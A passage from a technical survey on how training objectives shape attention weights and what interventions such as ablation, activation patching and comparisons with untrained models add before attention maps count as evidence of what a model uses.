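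If mixing in the hidden states is the problem, giving each word its own fixed score might help. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) multiplied each attention weight by a learned score for the word, which doesn't depend on context. They then removed the highest-ranked word and counted how often the prediction changed. With dot-product attention, the rate for rankings by weight alone fell from 5.4% to between 4.3% and 4.8%, depending on how they computed the score. For rankings by weights multiplied by their gradients, it rose from 8.2% to between 11.3% and 12.6%. The scores therefore improved the explanations that used gradients, but not those that used only the weights.

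### Sparsity in every layer

In the classifiers that Meister and colleagues describe, sparse attention selects among hidden states after an encoder has already mixed the words. A language model can instead have sparse attention in every layer, which also limits the mixing. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of positions in each head a gate that is either open or closed. The query and key determine the probability that it is open. They then trained existing language models further with the objective

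$$\min\ \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[\text{open gates in layer } l] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

The limit $\tau$ was slightly above the original loss, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo-7B. The models ended up using only 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention connections, respectively.

The gates act after softmax, and the remaining weights are not rescaled to sum to 1. A head with nothing to contribute can therefore close all its gates instead of attending to a sink such as BERT's separator. In GPT-2, most queries in most heads had no open connections. Unlike a small softmax weight, a closed gate also guarantees that no information passes directly between two positions through that head.

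Draye and colleagues tested which parts of the models mattered by replacing the outputs of heads with neutral values or with values from a different prompt. On a prompt that asks the model to continue a repeated string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original model's preference for the right letter, while the sparse model needed only 9. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

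These results come from interventions, so they are much better evidence of what a model uses than a sharp heat map. But they describe the sparse model, and the original GPT-2 did the same task with many more heads and almost the same loss. The sparse model's pattern therefore shows one way to solve the task, not necessarily the way the original solved it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main drawback. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

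Attention can also become very sharp when training goes wrong. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that doubling the learning rate of a vision transformer drove its attention entropy close to zero, and training then failed. In a separate test, they multiplied the attention scores by ten early in training. Entropy dropped and training became unstable, so the concentration itself seems to have contributed to the failure. When they did the same later in training, the model recovered but was less accurate than an unmodified one.

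### Accurate models that attend to the wrong segment

For most tasks, nobody knows where a model should attend. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) therefore introduces a task where this is known, called selective dependence classification. Each example is a mosaic of segments. One foreground segment determines the label, and the rest are background segments drawn at random. The training data include the labels but not the position of the foreground segment.

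In their model, a focus network scores each segment, and a classification network receives the weighted average of the segments. They measured how often the foreground segment received the highest score. This tests whether attention falls on the right segment, and it requires no human judgement.

Several of their small models classified every mosaic correctly but attended to the right segment in only about two-thirds of them. In one model with three classes, the focus network favoured the foreground segment for two classes and the background for the third. If the classes were cars, planes and birds, the model could recognise a bird mosaic because neither a car nor a plane stood out in the average. The heat map would then highlight a background picture, such as a dog, as the reason for the answer "bird". A simple focus network could have favoured the foreground for all three classes, but training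 didn't find it.

In a second model, the focus network was too simple to separate foreground from background, and the classification network compensated. In a third, the classification network was flexible enough to predict the label from an even average of all nine segments. It learned to do this before the focus network learned which segments to focus on, and after that there was little to gain from better attention.

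Pandey and colleagues noticed that the weights were usually spread out when a model was accurate but attended to the wrong segment. Sharp attention was therefore a good sign in models trained without a sparsity penalty, so they tried encouraging it, using mosaics of nine small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and artificial data. The table gives the accuracy and, after the slash, the share of mosaics in which the foreground segment had the highest score. "Inputs" means the model averages the segments themselves, and "features" means it averages the focus network's internal representations of them.

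| Attention | Photographs, inputs | Photographs, features | Artificial, inputs | Artificial, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95% / 80% | 95% / 86% | 99% / 78% | 100% / 87% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 95% / 80% | 95% / 84% | 99% / 77% | 100% / 88% |
| Sparsemax | 96% / 91% | 94% / 86% | 99% / 77% | 100% / 87% |
| Hard attention | 92% / 88% | 74% / 87% | 97% / 12% | 85% / 11% |

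Sparsemax clearly helped in only one of the four settings, so the paper's general claim that sparsity improves interpretability is too strong. With photographs as inputs, the entropy penalty made the weights sharper, lowering their average entropy from 1.03 to 0.81, but left the share of correctly placed attention unchanged. Sharp weights had been a useful sign of correct focus, but a reader who still relied on that sign after the penalty was added would trust the model more for no good reason.

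The reported 97% accuracy of hard attention on the artificial data is puzzling. Hard attention passes only the highest-scoring segment to the classification network. If that segment is a background one, the network can do little better than guess among the three classes. With photographs as inputs, accuracy should therefore be about $0.88 + 0.12/3 = 92\%$, which matches the table. On the artificial data, it should be only about 41%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so these figures are weak evidence that hard attention can be accurate while selecting background segments.

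The same paper reports more encouraging results for ordinary attention. Pandey and colleagues compared the attention of a photo-captioning network with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. When the network produced a word for an object, the similarity between the attention map and the box was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.24 for random maps. The network was not trained on the boxes, so its attention had learned something about where objects are. Keeping only the 20 largest of the 196 weights and making them equal lowered the similarity to 0.43.

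### Soft and hard attention

Ordinary attention is called soft because it blends many positions. Hard attention chooses one. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, explain why the two train so differently. Let $g_y(x)$ be the probability that the classification network gives to the correct label $y$ when it sees segment $x$. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\ln g_y\Big(\sum_j a_j x_j\Big), \qquad L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j a_j \ln g_y(x_j).$$

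Soft attention averages the segments and classifies the result. Hard attention classifies each segment separately and averages the losses. A further option, the marginal likelihood, averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{marginal}} = -\ln \sum_j a_j\, g_y(x_j).$$

Suppose there are three classes and two segments, with a weight of 0.6 on the foreground and 0.4 on the background. The classification network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for the foreground segment and 1/3 for the background. The hard loss is then about 0.45 and the marginal loss about 0.32. Moving all the weight to the foreground would lower both to 0.01, so training keeps increasing the foreground weight. With soft attention, the network can learn to recognise a car in a blend of 60% car and 40% something else, so its loss can approach zero while the weight stays at 0.6.

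Hard attention has the opposite difficulty at the start of training. If a mosaic has five equally weighted segments, four-fifths of the classification network's training signal comes from background, whose labels are effectively random. The classification network therefore learns slowly, and until it has learned something, training the focus network to find the foreground brings little benefit.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy solve a simplified version of the task exactly. In both cases, the foreground's score grows at a rate proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is its current weight. This is the familiar effect of softmax, which makes learning slow when a weight is close to 0 or 1. The rate also contains a second factor, which is

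$$\frac{\mu\,(C-1)}{C\,(e^{\alpha\mu} + C - 1)} \ \text{ for soft attention}, \qquad \frac{\ln(C\beta)}{C} \ \text{ for hard attention}.$$

$C$ is the number of classes, $\mu$ measures how strongly the classification network responds to the foreground, and $\beta$ is the probability it assigns to the correct class when its input is the foreground alone. With 20 classes and half the weight on the foreground, both factors are about 0.09 when $\mu$ is 2. When $\mu$ is 20, the soft factor falls to 0.0009 and the hard factor rises to 0.15. Once predictions are good, training therefore does almost nothing to make soft attention more exact.

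This suggested training with soft attention first and switching to hard attention later. Vashisht and Ramaswamy counted the mosaics in which the model was confident of the correct label and gave the foreground most of the weight. With five CIFAR-10 photographs per mosaic, such mosaics made up 37% of the total for soft attention, 38% for hard attention, 59% for the combination and 62% for the marginal likelihood. The combination was about as accurate as soft attention. The marginal likelihood did well on many tasks but quickly becomes impractical, because a five-word caption for an image with 196 patches already has $196^5$ ways to assign patches to words.

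The advantage was much smaller on mosaics from CIFAR-100, which has more classes. With five segments, soft attention alone reached 79% and the combination reached 83%. With 20 segments, both reached 67%. How much an objective improves attention evidently also depends on the data.

A moderate weight under soft attention may therefore mean only that training stopped improving the weights once the answers were good enough. Under hard attention, models tended to concentrate their weight whether the focus was right or wrong, so a weight close to 1 is little evidence that the focus is right.

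### Weights that carry a message

The most serious problem for the premise arises under an ordinary objective, because attention weights can contain information as well as select it. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that attends to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then identify the label from the position of the weight alone. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

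To see whether training produces such codes, they added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The query contained information from the whole review, but attention could fall only on the review's first five tokens and the four added ones. The added tokens were the same in every review, so their content could not help the classifier.

In the simpler of two versions, the model put 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews. In negative reviews, it put 37% on "B", 38% on "C" and 19% on "D". The attention layer had apparently computed the answer from the query and encoded it in the letters it attended to. Bai and colleagues, who kept the word vectors fixed, suggest that the model attended to "A" in positive reviews because the vector for "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

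A heat map of this model would suggest that the letter "A" makes a review positive. The map is faithful in that the later layers do depend on the weight on "A", but it doesn't show which words in the review led to the answer. The shortcut makes majority patterns especially hard to interpret, because tokens that occur in every text can always carry a code. The shortcut would look much like an attention sink, except that the weight on a sink need not differ between classes.

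The classifier behind the Gates map could in principle do something similar, though nobody has shown that it does. Its hidden states contain information from the whole biography, so the score at each word can depend on what the network has already computed about the occupation.

Bai and colleagues trace the shortcut to the fact that the attention layer and the later layers learn together. If the later layers only ever see "A" highlighted in positive reviews, they learn to treat the highlight itself as evidence. One remedy is to train the later layers with random attention weights first, then fix them and train only the attention layer. The other gives each example the weight

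$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ is the attention pattern. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a certain pattern occurs with positive reviews 90% of the time. Its positive examples get a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and its negative ones a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Both labels then have the same total influence, and the pattern alone no longer predicts the label.

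In the simpler version of the experiment, random pretraining lowered the attention on the four letters to 7% in positive reviews and 21% in negative ones. The weighting method lowered it to about 7% in both. In a version whose later layers take account of word order, weighting raised the figure for positive reviews slightly, from 17% to 21%, but lowered the one for negative reviews from 85% to 21%. The equal totals matter more than their size here, because a code has to differ between the classes. (Individual letters could still differ a little.)

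The remedies worked less consistently when Bai and colleagues used them to train networks that explain other models. Such a network selects a few words or pixels, and its score is how often the model being explained gives the same output from these alone. On IMDB, the score was 49% for a network that was also given the model's output, which made shortcuts easy. Random pretraining raised the score to 97%, and weighting raised it to 94%. On handwritten digits, random pretraining lowered the score from 95% to 66%, while weighting raised it to nearly 100%. Bai and colleagues think that random selections of pixels rarely contain enough information to learn from, whereas a few random words often reveal the tone of a review.

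### Attention trained to match human reasons

A training objective can reward attention to the words that people have marked as justifying a label. These marked words are called a rationale. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to classify posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They penalized the squared difference between the rationale and the attention weights of one of the network's 144 heads.

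They used two standard tests of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence the model loses when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it loses when only those words remain, so lower is better. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that first trains the network to predict the rationales as a separate task and then leaves attention free. The table combines results from both papers. Overlap measures agreement with the human rationale on a scale from 0 to 1.

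| Posts and training | Overlap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no rationales | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| English, rationale task first | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| English, attention penalty | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Portuguese, rationale task first | 0.447 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| Portuguese, attention penalty | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

On the English posts, the penalty roughly quadrupled the overlap. Comprehensiveness fell slightly and sufficiency improved, so the maps became far more plausible without a comparable gain in faithfulness. On the Portuguese posts, the penalty gave better results than the rationale task on all three measures. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also describes earlier results of training attention on rationales as mixed.

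Even a good score on these tests doesn't show that the network uses the trained head, because both tests remove words from the post and leave the head unchanged. Most hate speech classifiers will lose confidence when a slur is removed, so a head that always puts its weight on slurs will score well even if nothing depends on its output. Eilertsen and colleagues found that the method worked about equally well with any head in layers 6 to 11, which suggests that the attention map reflects the penalty more than any particular role of the head.

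In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) left trained BERT classifiers unchanged and trained a small separate network to predict human rationales from the classifiers' attention weights. On hate speech, the network's agreement with people was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. Since the classifiers stayed the same, the explanations became more plausible without any change in what BERT uses.

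*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that training on rationales made attention more plausible without reducing accuracy. If the network predicts equally well with and without the more plausible attention map, that is a further reason to doubt that the map shows what the task requires.

A sensible attention map also doesn't guarantee fair treatment of rare groups. In Eilertsen and colleagues' English results, one measure of how well the model separates toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups fell from 0.762 to 0.714. Another, which reflects toxic posts about such groups that the model misses, rose from 0.757 to 0.835.

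The rationales also contain a majority pattern, because Eilertsen and colleagues kept a word only if at least half the annotators who gave a rationale had marked it. But Muscato and colleagues report only moderate agreement between annotators on the English posts (0.49, where 1 is perfect). A head trained on these rationales learns which words most annotators chose, and its attention map leaves out a reason that only one of them noticed.

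Conversely, Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be trained to give certain words little attention while still depending on them. They concluded that interpreting attention weights requires knowing the training objective.

### Vision transformers with different tasks

None of the vision transformer objectives discussed here rewards a particular attention map, but they train the model on different tasks. A model trained with labels has to name the object in an image. In contrastive learning, the model sees altered versions of each image, such as different crops, and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other images. In masked reconstruction, the model has to fill in missing patches of an image.

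*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park et al., 2023) compared contrastive models with models trained by reconstruction. In the later layers, the contrastive models attended over long distances and captured the overall shape of objects, but their attention maps were nearly the same for every query patch and head. The models trained by reconstruction attended more locally, and their maps depended more on the query.

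Each pattern suits its task. Two crops of a photograph usually share the main object, so information about the object helps the model match them, whichever patch it starts from. A model filling in a missing patch of grass gets more help from the surrounding grass than from a distant bird. Neighbouring patches look alike in most images, so attention to neighbours reflects a majority pattern that is useful for reconstruction but may carry little information about what the image shows.

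Contrastive maps are similar across patches, which also changes how to read them. If every patch in an image produces a map that highlights a bird, the weights mostly reflect something about the bird's patches alone, rather than a relation between the bird and a particular patch of sky. The query bias in language models has a similar effect.

Some of the models in *Teaching Matters* (Walmer et al., 2023) were trained with labels. In their middle and later layers, attention broke down into sparse, repeating patterns that did not follow the objects, although the quality of the features continued to improve. Here, concentrated attention clearly doesn't mark what the model recognises, and someone who judged by the maps would wrongly think that the later layers had stopped doing useful work.

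They also found that models trained with every objective had heads that attend to the patch immediately next to the query in a fixed direction, such as the one to its left. All the models also separated the main object from the background by the early or middle layers. The objective therefore affects some heads and layers more than others, and a map from the last layer alone can exaggerate the differences between objectives.

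*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) later complicated the contrast between the objectives. The researchers examined large models trained with labels, with captions and without either. In many of them, a few patches, often in plain areas of background, had unusually long vectors and attracted heavy attention. These patches contained less information than others about their own part of the image and more about the image as a whole. When the researchers added extra tokens for the model to use instead, the attention maps became much smoother. A bright patch of sky in an attention map can therefore mark where the model stores information about the whole image, and differences between objectives in models without the extra tokens may partly reflect how each model stores that information.

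Models with different maps can also depend on the background in similar ways. In Kang and colleagues' patch-removal tests, two differently trained models relied most on the surroundings for the same three classes, so the photographs seem to have mattered more than the training objective.

### Language models before and after post-training

Companies usually train a language model first to predict text and then to follow instructions or earn rewards for good answers. This post-training changes the objective after most attention patterns have formed, so a heat map of the finished model's attention weights reflects both stages.

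*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu et al., 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. Tuned models relied more consistently on the instruction part of a prompt when generating answers. Their attention heads also captured more word relations involving instruction verbs, such as "write" or "summarise". Every instruction-tuning example contains an instruction, and following it lowers the loss, so both frequency and usefulness favour these patterns.

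Further training may leave the basic mechanism in place. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models track which object is in which box. The original model and versions fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic, used largely the same heads. The fine-tuned versions did better because parts of this mechanism worked better. Concentrated attention in a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created the pattern, unless the same head behaves differently in the original.

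Reinforcement learning may affect attention heads less steadily than training on worked solutions. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training on worked solutions gradually added stable heads for reasoning. With a common form of reinforcement learning, a smaller number of heads became active and then dropped out again as the reward changed. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every step in a successful answer receives credit, including steps that didn't help. An attention pattern that happened to accompany success in a few samples can therefore become stronger for a while, until many more samples cancel the effect.

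There is still much less evidence about attention after post-training than about small classifiers. Draye and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that a later training objective can transform attention maps. Their models kept almost the same loss with less than half a percent of their connections.

### Reading a weight under each objective

Anyone interpreting a heat map first has to ask whether the training objective would reward attention to the highlighted pattern even if that pattern were useless for the task. The rules in this table are based on the evidence for each kind of training.

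| Training | What a concentrated weight is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Average loss, soft attention | Attending to this position, or to something that occurs with it, lowered the loss at some point. The weight may also be a code for the answer. |
| Sparsemax or an entropy penalty | The model can predict well from few hidden states. The sharpness is partly the method's own effect, and each state may draw on many words. |
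| Gates in every layer, with a limit on the loss | The sparse model can pass information along this route. A closed gate is stronger evidence than an open one, because it rules out a direct connection in that head. |
| Hard attention | The prediction used the content of this position. The model may have been confident about the wrong one. |
| A penalty for departing from human rationales | The penalty worked. Whether the model uses the head is a separate question. |
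| Image labels | Attending there helped to produce features that separate the classes. In later layers, the position need not be on the object. |
| Contrastive learning | The position helps to match versions of an image. If the map is the same for every query, it doesn't show a relation with any particular patch. |
| Masked reconstruction | The position helps to predict missing content, often because it is nearby and looks similar. |
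| Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning | The pattern survived or grew during post-training. Only a comparison with the earlier model can show which. |

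## What has to be added before the weights count as evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models that use a cue concentrate their attention on it, and so do 60% of models that don't use it. The likelihood ratio for a concentrated heat map is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a model uses the cue should be only 61% confident after seeing the map.

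Now suppose that an intervention gives a positive result for 90% of models that use the cue and 10% of those that don't, which is a ratio of 9. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \times \frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 14.3, \qquad \frac{14.3}{1 + 14.3} \approx 93\%.$$

The intervention alone would have raised the probability to 90%, so the heat map adds about three percentage points. Independence here means that models with a concentrated map are no more likely than the rest to respond to the intervention, both among models that use the cue and among models that don't.

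The value of the map depends mainly on the 60%, the share of models that have the pattern among those that don't use the cue. If that share were only 5%, the ratio would be 19, and the map alone would justify a probability of 95% that a model uses the cue. Researchers therefore have to measure the share in models that they know don't use the cue, separately for majority and minority cases.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists comparisons of this kind among the safeguards that research on the inner workings of AI models neglects, but this doesn't establish that most studies of attention omit them.

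### Networks that have learned nothing

The easiest model to obtain that doesn't use a cue is an untrained copy of the same network, with random weights. *The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper gives a similar demonstration using a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on this model's internal vectors for 300 film review sentences could predict their sentiment to some extent. The model had learned nothing, but its vectors still differed from word to word, and those differences may have been enough for the classifier to work.

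For attention, the comparison requires drawing the same heat map for several untrained copies of the model. If their attention weights concentrate on the same pattern, as they did on apples in the price-prediction model, training does not explain the concentration.

Descriptions of features need the same check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia language models with those for Pythia models with random weights. A language model described what each feature responded to, and a standard score for these descriptions was similar in both cases. QK attribution also relies on described features, so a convincing list of feature pairs is not enough without an intervention.

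Comparing a model with an untrained copy can show that the architecture and the input alone don't produce a pattern, but it can't rule out the effect of word frequency. A trained model may attend to a word because it was common in training, and later layers may not use what the head outputs. A closer comparison would be a model trained on data in which the word is equally common but doesn't help with the task. For the biographies, one could balance the data so that "he" and "she" are equally frequent in every occupation. Heavy attention to "he" in the resulting model could not come from a link between that word and an occupation.

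### Training the same network again

Repeated training shows whether a pattern depends on one random starting point, as it did for some of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 small language model designs. They trained the designs with two, four or eight layers 50 times each, and those with twelve layers 5 times each. For each head in one run, they looked for the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of every other run.

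Similarity was measured by the cosine between two sets of weights, which is 1 when the sets are identical. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in an early layer but about 0.70 in a middle one. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

These figures may overstate how similar the heads are, because a shared attention sink raises their cosine similarity. Suppose one head has weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 on three tokens and another has 0.8, 0 and 0.2. Their cosine similarity is 0.94, although the sink is the only token they both attend to. In these models, the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 in every head, which helps make short prompts look alike.

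A pattern that returns in every run may still reflect its frequency in the data, since all the runs use the same data. A pattern may also be important in the only run where it appears. Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer.

### Removing a head

Ablation means disabling part of a network and measuring how the output changes. Researchers can set a head's output to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that using an average lowers the risk of creating internal states that never occur in normal use. If the network fails in such a state, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the head's information.

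*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a version that leaves the head in place but spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. This is closer to a test of the heat map, because it removes the pattern of weights but keeps the value vectors.

Two attention heads can have equally sharp heat maps but very different effects on the output when disabled. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* examines a model for tables with three heads per layer. The task was to calculate $a \cdot b + c$ from three columns. In the first layer, two heads had almost the same entropy, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling one of them changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either of the model's other two heads in any layer. Disabling the other had almost no effect. The finding comes from synthetic data, but one such case is enough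 to show that a model doesn't necessarily need a head whose attention is concentrated.

A small effect from disabling a head is harder to interpret because other parts of the network can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that later layers also compensate, imperfectly, for the loss of many individual heads. A head can therefore contribute a lot to a prediction even if disabling it barely changes the prediction.

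Other parts of a model can compensate for a deleted head without changing how they work. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of the correct answer and a later component always subtracts 40% of what the head adds, so together they contribute 2.4. Deleting the head removes the 4 but also the 1.6 subtraction, so the score falls by only 2.4. The later component appears to make up for the missing head, although it still follows the same rule.

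Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains compensation in general. They studied four language models that judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They changed the signal from these neurons by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and −1 when it is reversed. Within this range, the contribution of a later component was roughly

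$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component works against the signal in the normal model, and weakening the signal releases this opposition. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

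Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing components may not hold elsewhere. Most of the evidence also concerns neurons outside the attention layers. But in the older model GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

This account also explains why different ablation methods can give different results. Replacing a head's activity with zero, an average or activity from another input corresponds to a different dose in each case, and the dose depends on the data. Two studies could therefore report different effects for the same head without either being wrong.

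One remedy is to disable the main components and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this to find components that seem weak in the complete model but become important once the main ones are disabled. A component's importance in such a model depends on which other parts are still working, and a single ranking of heads doesn't capture that dependence.

Compensation and unnatural internal states both weaken an ablation as evidence. In the calculation above, compensation would lower the 90%, because some models that use the cue would show no effect. Unnatural states would raise the 10%, because some models that don't use it would fail anyway. If the figures became 50% and 25%, the ratio between them would drop from 9 to 2, and the final probability from 93% to 76%.

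### Replacing a head's activity

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with the activity from another input. Researchers can do this for a whole layer, a head or a single neuron, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. They could run a surgeon's biography once with "he" and once with "she", for instance, then insert one head's activity from the first run into the second. A common measure of the result is

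$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{original} - \text{altered}}.$$

Suppose the probability of "surgeon" is 0.9 with "he", 0.5 with "she", and 0.8 with "she" after the head is patched. Then $R$ is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, so patching the head restores three-quarters of the difference. This test is more specific than an ablation because the two inputs differ only in the pronoun. It also shows that later parts of the model respond when the head's activity changes with the pronoun. A second head might restore just as much, so the 0.75 is not this head's exclusive share.

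Patching and ablation can point to different parts of a network. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, the head with the large ablation effect in the first layer had its largest patching effect in the seventh. Patching everything in a layer restored almost all of the original prediction at every depth, so this result gives little information about where the computation happens. On a second dataset, inserting the original activity of some heads moved the prediction further from the original.

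A successful patch can also work through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues changed a model's output this way. Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The 2026 paper also cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who showed that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow as the two runs' internal states get further apart. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue should reduce this problem.

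Replacing a head's output changes both where the head attends and what information it takes from there. To separate the two, researchers can edit a feature only where the head calculates its attention scores, as Kamath and colleagues did for the name of Aunt Sally. The value vectors stay the same, so any effect must start with a change in the attention weights.

Even this edit has side effects because the weights sum to 1. In the earlier example with one score of 2.5 and nine of 0, removing a pair of features that contributes 1.5 to the first score lowers the first weight from 0.58 to 0.23 and raises each of the others from 0.05 to 0.09. The output may change because the first position contributes less or because the others contribute more. Later heads can also compensate, as they can after an ablation.

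### Interacting labels in tables

*The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) combined untrained copies with a test of the attention scores. It studied five tabular foundation models, which predict a label for a new row from a set of labelled rows without further training. To predict the price of a house, such a model might give each earlier sale a fixed weight based on the house's location and size. Or it might give less weight to a very expensive sale unless similar houses nearby also sold for a lot, so that the price of one house would change the weight of another.

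If $g$ is the prediction and $y_i$ is the label of row $i$, the influence of that row is $\partial g/\partial y_i$. Labels interact when changing one label alters the influence of another. An obvious test is therefore the second derivative

$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial y_i\,\partial y_j},$$

which is zero for a model with fixed weights.

A nonzero second derivative does not by itself prove that two labels interact, because the software rescales the labels to sum to 0 before the network receives them. Adding the term $(\sum_k y_k)^2$ to a fixed-weight model would therefore not change any prediction. But the second derivative of this term is 2 for every pair of labels, so the test would give a nonzero value for an interaction that never affects the output.

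Nguyen and colleagues corrected for such terms, then subtracted everything that a model could produce by transforming each label separately and adding up the results. The remainder must come from labels changing one another's influence. Across the five models and four datasets, it averaged 63% of the corrected total and was never less than 23%.

They also compared each model with 12 untrained copies that had random weights. Even after the first correction, the second derivatives were nonzero in the untrained copies too, as expected of any nonlinear network. A nonzero value is therefore no evidence that training produced it (the likelihood ratio is 1). The share due to interaction was much more informative. On the two datasets used for this comparison, it was at least 29% for every prediction by a trained model and at most 3.4% for every prediction by an untrained copy.

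Concentrated attention did not explain the difference. For two of the models, Nguyen and colleagues adjusted three random copies until their attention entropy matched the trained model's. The share due to interaction rose to only 16% for one model and 0.4% for the other.

To find out how labels influence one another, the researchers used the fact that a head's output $o$ can respond to a label in two ways:

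$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial y_i}\,v_j + \sum_j a_j\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial y_i}.$$

The first sum describes changes in the attention weights, and the second changes in the value vectors. Recalculating the derivatives as if labels could not affect the attention scores removes the first sum at every attention step. This reduced the measured interaction by 85% on average, with a range from 75% to 95% across the models, so most of the interaction passes through the attention scores. A heat map for one table can't reveal this, because it doesn't show how the weight on a row would change if another row had a different label.

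Blocking derivatives leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't show whether the models need these interactions. Nguyen and colleagues ran a further test on four of the models that did change the predictions. They stored the scores that a network calculates when all labels are zero, then used these scores with the real labels. Error increased in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the median error was about five times the original. This suggests that the models depend on their label-based scores, but the stored scores didn't match the internal vectors they were applied to, which may have caused some of the increase.

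Other models can do without such scores. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on data with outliers, and in some of them prevented the labels from affecting attention. These models had only 9% more error than the usual design, while a model that was linear in the labels had 96% more. As in the bracket experiments, a network may rely on a mechanism that the task doesn't require.

### Necessary heads whose state does not transfer

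Evidence that a model needs a head does not establish what the head does. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) distinguishes four findings that researchers often combine into one claim about a head's role. A head is necessary if disabling it damages performance. Information is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the head's activity. An ablation is reversible if restoring the head's original activity repairs the damage. The head's state is transferable if moving it to another prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation there.

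Quirke looked for these properties in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen, disabling five selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, which reduced the probability to about 15% of its original value. For other kinds of problem, the log probability fell by at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's positions. A classifier could also extract information about the task from the selected heads.

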